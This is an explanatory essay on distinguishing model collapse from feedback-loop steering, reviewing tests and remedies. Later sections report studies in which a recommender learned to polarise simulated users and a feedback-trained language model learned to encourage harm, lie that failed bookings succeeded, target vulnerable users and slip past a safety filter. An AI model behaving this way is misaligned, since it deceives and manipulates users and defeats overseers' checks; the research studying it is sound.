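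One remedy is to train each recommender only on data from its own users. Each recommender then has less data and makes worse recommendations, and if the groups differ in size, the effect may be larger for the smaller group. Brennan and colleagues describe a design with two equal groups and a third group outside the comparison. Equal group sizes matter even more when the system trains on generated data, because a smaller sample also speeds up collapse. Another remedy is to cluster similar users and assign each cluster to one version or the other.

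The site could instead switch the outer loop on and off for everyone in alternate months. This stops the versions from influencing each other within a month, but effects carry over into the next month. A reader who left during an "on" month is still missing during the next "off" month.

### Increase the sample size

Sampling error shrinks as datasets grow, which suggests another test. The team trains several chains with different numbers of examples per round, keeping the share of generated data and the sampler settings the same.

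Xu and colleagues' formula applies to a chain that estimates only the mean of a normal distribution. It gives an expected squared error of 0.1 after ten rounds of 100 examples each, and 0.01 after ten rounds of 1,000. If ten times as much data cuts a real system's excess error by roughly a factor of ten, sampling error is the likely cause. There is no reason to expect steering to shrink this way, and it may even grow, because an outer loop with more data can detect smaller gains from changing the audience.

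The team can plot excess error against 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of examples per round, and extend the line to 1/*n* = 0 to estimate how much error would remain with unlimited data. The remaining error may come from steering, but low-temperature sampling and imperfect training can also cause errors that more data won't remove.

A fixed share of inaccurate synthetic data can also cause error that more data with the same mix doesn't remove. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves this for linear regression. Suppose the real examples follow one rule and the synthetic examples a slightly different one. With unlimited data, the fitted model is a weighted average of the two rules. If the synthetic share is *p*, the extra error is *p*² times the average squared gap between the rules' predictions.

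Dohmatob and colleagues emphasise that even 1% synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving performance. The remaining error may be too small to matter, since under the formula it is one ten-thousandth of the squared gap at 1% synthetic data and one hundredth at 10%. Repeating the test with less synthetic data helps to identify this source of error. In the linear model, halving the synthetic share cuts the remaining error to a quarter, while a gain from steering users need not fall at all.

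### Swap in another model's outputs

The team can also replace the model's own text in the training set with the same amount of text from another model, written for the same prompts. For a recommender, the team can show readers another system's recommendations and train on the resulting clicks. In both cases, the learner's outputs no longer affect its next dataset, so training no longer rewards steering, which should fade with further training.

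Collapse is harder to predict here. The replacement text is still a finite sample from an imperfect model, but it may be missing different things. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?*, studied several developers whose models train on shared public data, private data and a pool of text from all the models. Using theory for linear models and experiments with language models, they found that other models' text can supply concepts that a model's own data lacked, but can also make the models perform more alike on shared tasks.

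Both effects can occur without any reward for changing the data. So if quality recovers after the swap, the original problem could have been collapse, and if the outputs become more alike, that isn't evidence of steering. The swap is most useful when the other model was trained on different sources. Vu and colleagues note that early GPT, Llama and PaLM models were all trained on Wikipedia and collections of books, so models like these may well lack some of the same rare facts.

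### Compare the shift under different policies

The size of a shift means little without a baseline. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared three recommenders on the same simulated users. One learned to maximise engagement over a long horizon, one was myopic, and one chose at random. Users with certain preferences were easier to satisfy because their choices were more predictable.

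The long-horizon recommender pulled most users towards one set of preferences, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. Under the random recommender, preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way. Total engagement was 7.49 with the long-horizon recommender and 5.71 with the myopic one. But when Carroll and colleagues valued the chosen items by the preferences users had at the start, the long-horizon recommender scored −0.08 and the myopic one scored 1.99.

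The extra shift under the long-horizon recommender is evidence that its training revealed an incentive to shift future data. Model collapse should appear under every policy if the share of generated training data is the same.

These baselines are imperfect. A random recommender also influences people, so it only approximates how they would change on their own. The myopic recommender may be exploiting correlations between its policy and its users. Because the researchers designed the simulation so that a long-horizon learner would manipulate preferences, the size of the difference is weak evidence about real platforms.

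Carroll and colleagues also tried to predict the shift before deployment, by training a model of users on past interactions and simulating new recommenders on it. The simulation correctly ranked the long-horizon recommender below one trained to limit preference shifts, but it overestimated the long-horizon recommender's combined score as 8.91, when the true score was 6.33. Such forecasts are better for ranking recommenders than for showing that one is safe.

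### Estimate how strongly the model affects its data

Hardt shows how to estimate the strength of a feedback loop from three successive retrained models. Suppose the average outcome for an item *x*, such as how long people watch a video, is

*s*(*x*) + β*f*(*x*)

where *f*(*x*) is the deployed model's prediction, *s*(*x*) is the part that doesn't depend on the model, and β is the feedback strength. (This β is unrelated to the smoothness β in the convergence condition.) If each new model fits these averages exactly, then *f*_{t+1} = *s* + β*f*_t. Subtracting one round from the next removes *s*:

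*f*_{t+2} − *f*_{t+1} = β(*f*_{t+1} − *f*_t)

For a single prediction, β is the later change divided by the earlier one. For many items, the team multiplies the two changes for each item, averages the products, and divides by the average squared earlier change. If training adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction, the team must multiply the result by 1 + δ.

In the biased coin example, retraining moved the forecast from 50% to 70% and then to 74%. The changes are 20 and 4 percentage points, so β is 4/20 = 0.2, which matches the rule that generated the data. The model-independent part is 70% − 0.2 × 50% = 60%. Dividing it by 1 − 0.2 gives the stable forecast, 75%, without further retraining.

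The method assumes that the response is linear and constant over time, and that each fit is exact. If the coin's chance of heads had risen by 4 points for an outside reason before the last refit, the third forecast would have been 78% and the estimate 0.4, twice the true value. Sampling noise lowers the estimate, because if the middle model comes out too high by chance, the earlier change looks too large and the later one too small. Once retraining has settled, almost all the remaining changes are noise, and a true β of 0.2 would produce estimates around −0.4. The estimate is therefore most useful just after a large change to the model.

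β measures influence on average outcomes, and this is different from an incentive to use that influence. At the clinic, the posted time affects the variance of waits but not their mean. Starting from a sign of 0.8 hours, retraining gives 1.0 and then 1.0 again, so the estimated β is 0. Yet the clinic could still lower its error by posting 1.2.

The reverse can also happen. Suppose an outcome averages 0.6 + 0.2*f* and its variance never changes. Then β is 0.2, but the stable forecast of 0.75 also minimizes expected squared error, so steering the outcome can't reduce the error further. Even where steering would reduce error, β doesn't show whether the training process would teach the system to steer.

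### A two-by-two example

When both problems may be present, a team can vary fresh data and the outer loop independently. Suppose a news site has an assistant that answers readers' questions. With fresh data on, journalists write half of the answers in each round's training set. With fresh data off, the assistant's own answers replace the journalists' answers, so the training set stays the same size.

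With the outer loop on, the site tries several versions for a month, each with its own readers, and keeps the one whose readers reject the fewest answers. With it off, the site chooses between versions by scoring them on the same recorded questions. These numbers are invented for illustration and show the results after six rounds:

| Outer loop | Fresh data | Errors on frozen human test | Answers rejected by current readers |
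|---|---|---|---|
| Off | On | 10% | 10% |
| Off | Off | 16% | 9% |
| On | On | 13% | 7% |
| On | Off | 25% | 3% |

With the outer loop off, removing fresh data adds 6 percentage points of error, which is the effect of collapse. With fresh data included, turning on the outer loop adds 3 points, which is the effect of steering. If the two effects simply added up, the system with both problems would have an error of 19%. Its error is 25%, so the interaction adds another 6 points. This system has the highest error of the four, but it ranks best when judged by rejected answers.

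One possible cause of the interaction is that the outer loop favours versions that give safe answers to common questions and drive away readers who ask unusual ones. Without journalists' answers in the training set, later models can't relearn what these versions leave out. The table alone can't confirm this, so the team would have to examine the answers and check which readers left.

The effect of collapse also depends on the outer loop. Removing fresh data raises the error rate by 6 points with the loop off and 12 with it on. The estimates are noisy too. If each error rate has an independent standard error of 1 point, the interaction has a standard error of 2, because it combines four measurements. The 3-point steering effect is only about twice its standard error of 1.4, so the team would need to repeat the experiment before relying on it.

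*How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) compares training on only synthetic data with training on a mixture of real and synthetic data, which is close to the fresh-data switch. Krueger and colleagues tested the outer-loop switch. The idea of combining the two switches is based on the mechanisms behind the two problems, not on a published experiment.

The questions used to collect fresh data should come from people who haven't used the assistant. If the journalists answer only questions from current readers, their answers are human-written, but the mix of questions still reflects any steering.

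### Common mistakes in reading the results

Evidence of a revealed incentive has to show that the behaviour depends on the benefit from the shift in the data. For example, the behaviour might stop when candidates can no longer influence the data used to score them. A shift in the data does not prove an incentive by itself, and neither do outputs that become more alike. Speech recognition that works badly for non-native speakers, an example from Pagan and colleagues, can drive them away even if nothing in training rewards their departure.

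The absence of steering also doesn't show that an incentive is hidden. If none of 20 independent runs shows steering, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. A team can learn more by running its training pipeline on unit tests like Krueger and colleagues'. If the pipeline learns to steer in those tests, the team can't assume that the incentive is hidden on the real site, where steering may just be harder to find.

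A test set contaminated with generated text can hide collapse completely. Suppose a model's error on human text rises from 20% to 26%, while its error on text generated in the training loop falls from 20% to 14%. On a test set with equal amounts of each, the average error is 20% both times. Reading a few outputs won't reliably reveal the problem either. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models kept writing fluent, confident text long after their factual accuracy had begun to fall.

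*SynthSentry* screens collections of text for synthetic material. The tool measures the variety of words, the frequency of rare word sequences, and how much several small language models disagree about how predictable each document is. It then compares these measurements with a reference sample from before generative models were widely used. Legal, clinical and programming text is naturally repetitive, so it can look synthetic. With a simple threshold, the tool raised false alarms four times as often as intended, and Myakala and colleagues had to correct the calibration. The tool still needs a clean reference sample, so a team with a reliably dated archive of human data should build its test set from that archive.

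### Tests and predictions

| Test | Basis | If the problem is collapse | If the problem is steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on frozen human data and loop data | Published for collapse, reasoned for steering | Loss on human data rises, and loss on loop data may fall | Loss on loop data falls, and loss on human data may stay flat |
| Replay to a passive learner | Published by Ostrovski and colleagues for another purpose, reasoned here | The passive learner degrades about as much | The steering behaviour disappears if the learner only scores its own predictions |
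| Switch the outer loop or credit horizon | Published by Krueger and colleagues for steering, reasoned for collapse | Little change | Steering weakens when the loop is off or the horizon is short |
| Increase the sample size | Theory from Xu and colleagues for collapse, reasoned for steering | The part due to sampling error shrinks | No reason to shrink, and it may grow |
| Swap in another model's outputs | Related experiments by Vu and colleagues, reasoned as a test | Quality may recover or keep falling, depending on what the other model lacks | Steering stops paying and should fade |
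| Compare with a myopic or random policy | Published by Carroll and colleagues in simulation, reasoned for collapse | Similar under every policy if the generated share is the same | Larger shift under the long-horizon policy |

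## Preventing collapse, and why the remedies leave incentives in place

If the tests point to collapse, the easiest remedy is often to stop discarding data. In the chains that degraded fastest, each model was trained only on its predecessor's output. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this practice, called replacement, with accumulation, in which each round's output is added to a pool that still contains the original real data.

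### Keeping the old data

They work out the difference exactly for linear regression. The real dataset has *T* examples, each with *d* independent inputs and a target equal to a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise of variance σ². The first model estimates the weights by least squares, then generates new targets for the same inputs, with noise of the same variance. Later models do likewise. The error is the average squared gap between a model's predictions and those of the true weights. For the first model, its expected value is

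*A* = σ²*d*/(*T* − *d* − 1)

Under replacement, every round adds the same amount again, so the *n*th model's error is *nA*. Under accumulation, the *i*th batch makes up only 1/*i* of the pool when it arrives. Its noise moves the fitted weights 1/*i* as far and adds 1/*i*² as much squared error, so the *n*th model's error is

*A*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's under replacement and 1.63 times under accumulation.

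The pool is also larger than a dataset that is replaced each round, but size alone doesn't explain the result. With a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output, the error reaches about 5.2*A* after 100 rounds and keeps growing, roughly with the logarithm of *n*.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models. They trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters from scratch in every round on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Replacement raised the test loss for every model size and temperature they tried, while accumulation kept it level or lowered it. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data here were already synthetic. The experiment still tests whether a chain drifts away from its starting data.)

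Accumulation worked less well for variational autoencoders, a kind of image generator, trained on photographs of faces. Their error kept rising, though much more slowly than under replacement. The generated faces still varied in major ways, such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. This looks like tail loss, even though every original photograph was still in the pool. A rare case that later models don't reproduce becomes a smaller share of the pool as generated data is added. If five sentences in a million mention a fact and later models never write it, the fact appears five times in ten million sentences once the pool holds ten equal batches.

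Dey and Donoho (2024) prove in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* that the π²/6 limit extends beyond linear regression to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. Their result holds for a fixed number of rounds as the batches become infinitely large, so it doesn't give the batch size needed for a chain of a given length.

In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) study maximum-likelihood estimation, which picks the parameters that make the training data most probable. Under their conditions, the batch size only has to grow as a power of the logarithm of the number of rounds for the estimated parameters to very probably stay within a distance of order 1/√*n* of the true ones. Here *n* is the batch size. This holds even though the share of real data in the pool shrinks towards zero.

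The conditions are that the likelihood changes smoothly with the parameters and that the data determine a unique value for every parameter. Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy them, at least approximately. The second condition looks doubtful for large networks, which usually have many parameter settings that give the same outputs.

Without such conditions, accumulation can fail badly. Barzilai and Shamir construct distributions that maximum likelihood learns correctly from real data but not from a growing pool. In one construction, the first model is excellent and the second has a substantial chance of being bad. In another, collapse eventually happens at any batch size, and larger batches may delay it only slightly. These distributions are artificial and would not occur in practice, but they show that accumulation does not always work.

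### Adding fresh data

Accumulation limits further damage but doesn't repair the first model, because the error in the regression example never falls below *A*. The loop needs fresh data to improve.

Hardt calculates how quickly fresh data reduce the error from an inaccurate first model. He assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so the only error is the gap between the first model's distribution and the real one. If a fraction *f* of each round's training data is fresh and the rest comes from the latest model, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − *f*. With 10% fresh data, the gap falls below half its original size after seven rounds.

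The fraction may also shrink over time. If no round is entirely fresh, the gap closes completely if and only if the fractions add up to infinity:

*f*₁ + *f*₂ + *f*₃ + … = ∞

Fractions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on satisfy this condition, because their sum grows without limit. Fractions of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on don't, so half the original gap never closes.

Keeping old outputs slows the correction down. Each round multiplies the gap by 1 minus that round's fresh data as a share of the whole pool, and this share falls as the pool grows. If every round adds the same amount of data, the gap after *t* rounds shrinks like *t*^(−*f*), where *f* is the fresh share of each addition. If the initial pool is one batch and 10% of each new batch is fresh, halving the gap takes about 1,500 rounds, compared with seven when old outputs are discarded.

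Hardt's calculation leaves out sampling error, which weakens the case it seems to make for discarding old data. Suppose a team estimates the mean of a normal distribution, discards each batch after use and includes 10% fresh real data in the next. The squared error eventually settles at about 5.3 times that of a single all-real batch of the same size. Pooling the data from every round averages the noise over all rounds, so the error can keep falling, even if slowly. It would be best to discard old model outputs and keep old real data, but this requires telling them apart.

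Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, include sampling error and assume that nobody can tell them apart. In each round, a batch of real and generated samples joins the pool, and the team refits a normal distribution to everything. They prove that the fitted distribution converges to the real one exactly when this sum, over all rounds, is infinite:

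(real share of the batch) × (batch's share of the pool)

Hardt's condition for accumulating language-model data is the same, although his derivation doesn't involve sampling error. With batches of equal size, a batch's share of the pool falls like 1/*t*, so the share of real data in each new batch can shrink only very slowly. A share of 1/ln(*t* + 2) is enough, but 1/√*t* and 1/*t* are not. If the team discarded old outputs, a share of 1/*t* would be enough in Hardt's calculation.

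Any constant real share above zero also guarantees convergence, but it may take absurdly long. Turgeman and Tirer find a threshold at one half. If generated samples make up less than half of each new batch, the squared error of the mean falls in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is the size of the pool, just as it would with all-real data. Above one half, it falls more slowly:

| Generated share of each batch | Squared error falls like | Growth in the pool needed to halve the error |
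|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/*N* | 2 times |
| 75% | 1/*N*^0.5 | 4 times |
| 90% | 1/*N*^0.2 | 32 times |
| 99% | 1/*N*^0.02 | About 10¹⁵ times |

A few rounds of rising error don't prove that a mixture of real and generated data will fail. In their simulation, which started with 20 real samples and added 10 per round, the error rose by 25% at a generated share of 90% and by 62% at 99% before it began to fall.

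Turgeman and Tirer also trained a diffusion model repeatedly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Image quality, measured by FID, was always better than at the start when every batch included some real images. Without real images, quality never improved, but it didn't worsen without limit. When the share of generated images was high, the improvement eventually stopped, which the theory doesn't predict. They suggest that their simple model and training method may be responsible.

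### Filtering and checking generated data

A team that can identify generated samples can remove them, and Turgeman and Tirer calculate how much this would help if detection were perfect. In a pool of a million samples, with 90% to 95% of each batch generated, an estimate of the mean from the unfiltered pool is only about as accurate as one from a thousandth of the pool's real samples. If less than half of each batch is generated, the benefit of filtering stays below a fixed limit however large the pool gets.

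Even an imperfect detector might help a lot. Suppose 90% of incoming text is generated, and a detector removes 95% of it along with 5% of the human text. Generated text then makes up 32% of what remains, which is below the threshold. This calculation assumes that the detector's mistakes are random, but they usually aren't. A tool like SynthSentry, which can misclassify repetitive legal or clinical text as machine-written, could cause some of the narrowing that the team wants to prevent. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* also mentions watermarking generated content so that developers can filter it out later. This only works for generators whose owners take part.

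Verification means keeping only the generated data that pass an outside check, such as a unit test for code or a person's judgement. Barzilai and Shamir cite several studies in which even minimal feedback from the ground truth substantially reduced the risk of collapse. For example, if 80% of a model's answers are correct and a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, about 97% of the accepted answers are correct.

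But a checker can't add solutions that the model never produced, so if an unusual kind of correct solution is missing from the outputs, it will be missing from the accepted outputs too. Checking also didn't prevent decline when Song and colleagues retrained code models on the models' own programs. Every model ended below its starting score, whichever filter they used. How much verification helps therefore depends on whether the main problem is wrong outputs or missing ones.

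### Does a small synthetic share still do harm?

*Strong Model Collapse* seems to contradict the more hopeful results, because in its linear model a lasting share of inaccurate synthetic data leaves an error that more data can't remove. For large datasets, Dohmatob and colleagues put the total error at approximately

σ²*d*/*n* + *p*²*c*²

where *n* is the total number of examples, *p* is the synthetic share, and *c*² is the average squared gap between the two rules. Take σ² = 1, *d* = 100, *c*² = 1 and a synthetic share of 10%. With 10,000 examples the error is 0.02, and with a million it is still 0.0101. With only real data, it would fall from 0.01 to 0.0001.

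Part of the disagreement is about the word "collapse", which has at least eight definitions, so the calculations described here can all be correct at once. In their theory, Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it only for error that grows without limit. Dohmatob and colleagues use it for performance that stops improving with more data. The error of 0.0101 is bounded, so it isn't collapse in the first sense. The error in the accumulation result can end up 64% above the first model's, which is collapse if the word means any loss of accuracy.

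The assumptions differ too. Dohmatob and colleagues hold *c*² fixed as the dataset grows, so the synthetic examples never get more accurate. Barzilai and Shamir point out that this isn't a loop, because the synthetic examples come from a separate distribution rather than from a model trained on the growing data. In a loop, the synthetic rule comes from an earlier model, which is closer to the truth when batches are larger. If *c*² shrinks like 1/*n*, so does the whole error, and there is no plateau.

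The right assumption for real systems depends mainly on whether the gap between generated and human text closes as models improve. Part of the gap will probably remain, because low sampling temperatures favour common phrases however well the model has learned, and fine-tuning can give a model a recognisable style. To that extent, a fixed *c*² is more realistic, even if its value is small.

The experiments support the plateau more clearly for images than for text. When Dohmatob and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits with some synthetic labels, the gains from more data slowed and then stopped. For text, they mixed children's stories written by GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter language model, with the original collection. Moderate amounts of synthetic text delayed the gains from more data. The researchers expect a plateau, or at least very slow improvement, with still more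 data, but the experiment didn't reach one.

Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't solve the problem in the linear model. As real data become plentiful, the best weight for the synthetic examples approaches zero, which amounts to discarding them. But synthetic examples can help when real data are scarce. With the same σ² and *d*, 1,000 real examples give an error of about 0.11, and adding 9,000 synthetic ones with a small gap, *c*² = 0.01, reduces it to about 0.02. A developer could reasonably accept the plateau for that improvement.

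Public information about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, doesn't show which case applies. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that Meta used 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1, 2 trillion for Llama 2 and 15 trillion for Llama 3, and they presume that both human and machine text accumulated in these datasets. The growth fits accumulation better than replacement, but token counts don't show how much of the text came from models or how much old text each dataset kept. Turgeman and Tirer write that developers still commonly use uncurated data. Developers also add synthetic text on purpose, often by rephrasing human text, which keeps it closer to a human source than a model's unprompted output.

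### Why fresh human data don't remove the incentive

The proofs about fresh data assume that the real distribution is fixed. Hardt's fresh text always comes from the same source, and Turgeman and Tirer draw their real samples from one normal distribution. No model in the loop can change that source or that distribution, so the steering term for the real data is zero by assumption.

This assumption fails for the news site. All its clicks come from people, and new ones arrive every day, so the real share is 100% in every round. That easily satisfies both conditions, and a provenance filter would keep every click. The recommender could still raise its accuracy from 70% to 90% by driving away the less predictable readers. It influences its future data through people's responses, so collecting more of them doesn't remove that influence. Strictly, such clicks aren't fresh, because the site has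 already influenced who clicks and on what. A provenance check that only tests whether a person made each click doesn't detect that influence.

Accumulation can weaken the incentive if an outer loop scores candidates on the whole pool. If half the pool is old clicks, which no candidate can change, the gain from losing those readers is 10 percentage points instead of 20. This protection fades as new clicks outnumber old ones, and it is absent if the team picks the winner by live results, as in an ordinary A/B test.

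Verification doesn't help much either. A team can confirm that a real reader clicked on an article and finished it, but the reader's tastes may still have changed because of what the site showed them earlier. To catch this, the team would have to check whether the site had influenced the reader.

### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that learns entirely from clicks. It makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user, for example, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from either of the other sources.

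Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, showing users articles from the opposing side gradually makes them more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 75%. They based the rule on research finding that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they greatly simplified that finding.

The rule makes it worthwhile to give up clicks now for more clicks later. Always showing left-wing articles to the strong-left user, without polarising them, earns an average of 12 clicks. Showing *k* right-wing articles first, if that is enough to reach the 75% limit, earns

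0.1*k* + 0.75(30 − *k*)

This is more than 12 for any *k* up to 16. The recommender used Q-learning and trained on five types of user, from strong left to strong right. It had data on how often a user had clicked on each source but not on the user's underlying preferences.

With left-wing users, the recommender learned a three-stage strategy. In roughly the first quarter of the session, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist articles, and the clicks revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, which these users seldom clicked on. In the second half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the users had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With centrists, for whom polarisation offered no such benefit, it largely followed their initial preferences. The strategy also appeared with types of user that weren't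 in the training set.

The middle stage is the best evidence that the recommender was changing users to get more clicks later. Left-wing users rarely click on right-wing articles at first, so the recommender would gain little from showing them so many unless this raised later clicks. None of the articles or clicks came from a generative model trained in the loop, and no remedy for collapse would have changed the payoff from shifting users.

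Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude alternative that recommended sources at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned similar rewards. They conclude that a recommender could do about as well without deliberately polarising anyone, yet repeated training kept producing the polarising strategy. The comparison slightly favours the alternative, because about a third of its random recommendations would also come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident.

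The simulation shows that a standard algorithm can find and use such an effect when it exists. Kasirzadeh and Evans built the effect into the simulated users, so the simulation doesn't measure how large it is on a real platform.

### Language models trained on user ratings

Language models can also learn from their users' reactions, such as a thumbs up or down. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already had safety training. In each round, they collected its conversations with simulated users, labelled those with especially good or bad ratings, and trained the model to produce more replies like the good ones and fewer like the bad ones. Other language models played the users and gave the ratings.

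There were four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy talk, users wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and rated the reply higher if it encouraged them.
- In political questions, users preferred replies that agreed with their views.
- In booking assistance, the model's booking tool failed, but users couldn't see this and gave bad ratings if the model mentioned an error.
- In action advice, users were unsure whether to try something harmful. If they did it, they had a good experience and gave higher ratings later in the conversation.

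The model learned harmful behaviour in all four within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and violence, agreed with extreme political views, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, and left out the risks of harmful actions to make users more likely to take them. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

In another version of therapy talk, only 2% of users gave high ratings to harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and to give the others appropriate advice. One would expect this if it can tell them apart, because encouraging everyone would displease the other 98%, and encouraging only the 2% would not. The conversations described these users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the result also held without this description.

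Being in a small group therefore doesn't protect people from this problem, and it makes the problem harder to find. In standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original. Asking the model to reason before it replied didn't help much. In a related version with 10% vulnerable users, the model almost always used its written reasoning to justify the harmful advice as good for the user.

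Williams and colleagues tried two remedies that resemble those for collapse. The first was to mix in outside data, taken from existing safety-training datasets of preferred and rejected replies. In a collapse experiment, a 75% share of outside data would easily meet the conditions for fresh data. Here, even 75% wasn't particularly effective. In therapy conversations, the model scored better on safety tests but kept the harmful behaviour, which the other 25% of the data still rewarded.

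The second remedy was a form of verification in which another model, GPT-4o-mini, read each conversation and removed the ones it judged harmful before training. The team tried four versions of this filter. These versions often reduced the harm, but none was clearly best. In therapy talk and political questions, the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter had let through. In booking assistance, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at their destination. This behaviour is harder for a checker to recognise as harmful.

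### Gaming a rating or changing the user

Some of these results don't involve steering in the sense of moving the data distribution. In therapy talk and political questions, the conversation ends after one reply, so the model is rewarded for giving users what they already rate highly, not for changing them. The mix of users and prompts stays the same from round to round, so the improvement belongs to the learning term. The measure is at fault because it gives high scores to harmful replies.

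| Setting | What the learner gains from | Does it gain later from changing the user? |
|---|---|---|
| Political recommender, Kasirzadeh and Evans | Clicks over 30 recommendations | Yes, polarised users click more |
| Therapy talk, Williams and colleagues | The rating of a single reply | No |
| Political questions, Williams and colleagues | The rating of a single reply | No |
| Booking assistance, Williams and colleagues | Ratings over two turns | Mostly no, since the main gain comes from hiding the failure |
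| Action advice, Williams and colleagues | Ratings over two turns, including after the user has acted | Yes, but only within the conversation |

Action advice is the partial exception because the first reply affects what the user does, which affects the later rating. Williams and colleagues call this set-up unrealistic, since real harmful actions don't reliably lead to a good experience within the same conversation. They also tried giving credit over up to ten steps, but training was too unstable to produce significantly more harm than one or two steps did. Their study is therefore strong evidence that models can learn to game ratings, but only weak evidence about whether they would learn to change people over weeks.

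A better measure, such as a rating from someone who can see that the booking failed, would remove much of the reward for gaming. It might do nothing about the political recommender, because by the end the polarised users really did want the articles they clicked on.

Both studies used simulated people. The 2026 evidence from real platforms, such as Pinterest's A/B tests and Luo and colleagues' study of sleep reminders, doesn't show whether a recommender has learned to change people for later gain.

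## Removing incentives, and why a learner without them can still collapse

Fresh data and filters don't remove the reward for steering future data, so remedies have to change how training assigns credit. Each remedy blocks one way a learner can raise its score by influencing its later data.

### Short horizons and no outer loop

Setting the discount factor to 0 removes credit for later rewards within a learner's own training. An outer loop that selects among learners can still favour those that have put their environments into a good state. Removing the loop, or having it score every candidate on the same recorded data, prevents this. Neither change removes the correlation between a learner's present and past actions, which was enough to make some of Krueger and colleagues' Q-learning agents cooperate.

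A short horizon also leaves a learner free to game its present score, as Williams and colleagues' therapy model did.

### Context swapping

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping for teams that want to keep an outer loop. It needs as many copies of the environment as there are learners, and it works like this:

1. Each learner starts in its own copy, makes an observation, acts and receives a reward.
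2. All the learners move one copy along in a fixed rotation. Each copy stays in the state in which the last learner left it.
3. Each learner acts in its new copy, and the rotation continues after every step.
4. At the usual interval, the outer loop ranks the learners and replaces the worst with copies of the best.

If there are more learners than steps between rankings, no learner returns to a copy of the environment it has left before the next ranking. A learner that gives up reward to improve its environment therefore helps whichever learner arrives next and falls behind it in the ranking. This assumes that the copies don't influence each other.

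In the earlier example, one of five cooperating agents switches to defecting, and the outer loop ranks the agents after every step. Without swapping, the defectors soon earned −1/2 in the environments they had spoiled, and cooperation returned. With swapping, the defector moves into a copy of the environment that a cooperator has just left and earns 1/2 again. Any cooperator that arrives after a defector earns −1, the lowest possible reward, so the outer loop replaces it with a defector. Within a few steps all five agents defect, which counts as passing this test.

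In both unit tests, swapping brought steering down to nearly the level of learners with no outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals. With 10 learners and an interval of 1, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. One possible reason is that some agents were lucky in which learner they followed. The previous learner's action changes the reward by 1, while the agent's own action changes it by only 1/2. In a fixed rotation, each agent always follows the same learner, so a cooperator that follows another cooperator can keep outranking a defector that follows a defector.

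Swapping also made Q-learning pass in every run. The agent's last action no longer determined its current state, so cooperating was no longer correlated with finding a cooperative environment.

On the simulated news site, however, swapping combined with population-based training had no significant effect on how fast or how far the users changed. Without population-based training, swapping mainly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to the copies diverging. Each may end up with a different dominant type of user, so the best recommendations for one audience can be wrong for the next.

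Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, reran this simulation with 100 random seeds and found that swapping could increase the drift in users' interests. The drift was smaller at first because the recommenders learned more slowly. But training on many audiences eventually made the recommenders more accurate, so they showed users more of what they already liked, and the drift became larger than it was without swapping.

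They also point out that swapping only weakens the incentive, because each learner returns to the same copies. With 20 copies and 2,000 steps, a learner visits each copy about 100 times.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar and colleagues propose giving the learner no credit for effects it has by changing one chosen part of the environment, such as the user's preferences. They call a part of the environment delicate, as with political beliefs, if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberately influencing it can easily do harm.

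Let *Z*_*a* be the delicate state that follows from action *a*, and let *U* be the total reward. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest *U*(*a*, *Z*_*a*). A path-specific objective replaces the delicate state with the one that would have followed from some default action *ā*:

*U*(*a*, *Z*_*ā*)

This removes only the steering that works through *Z*, not the learning. The learner still gets credit for every other effect of its action.

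Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1. A short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push that person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The agent therefore has no incentive either to move the person or to keep them there.

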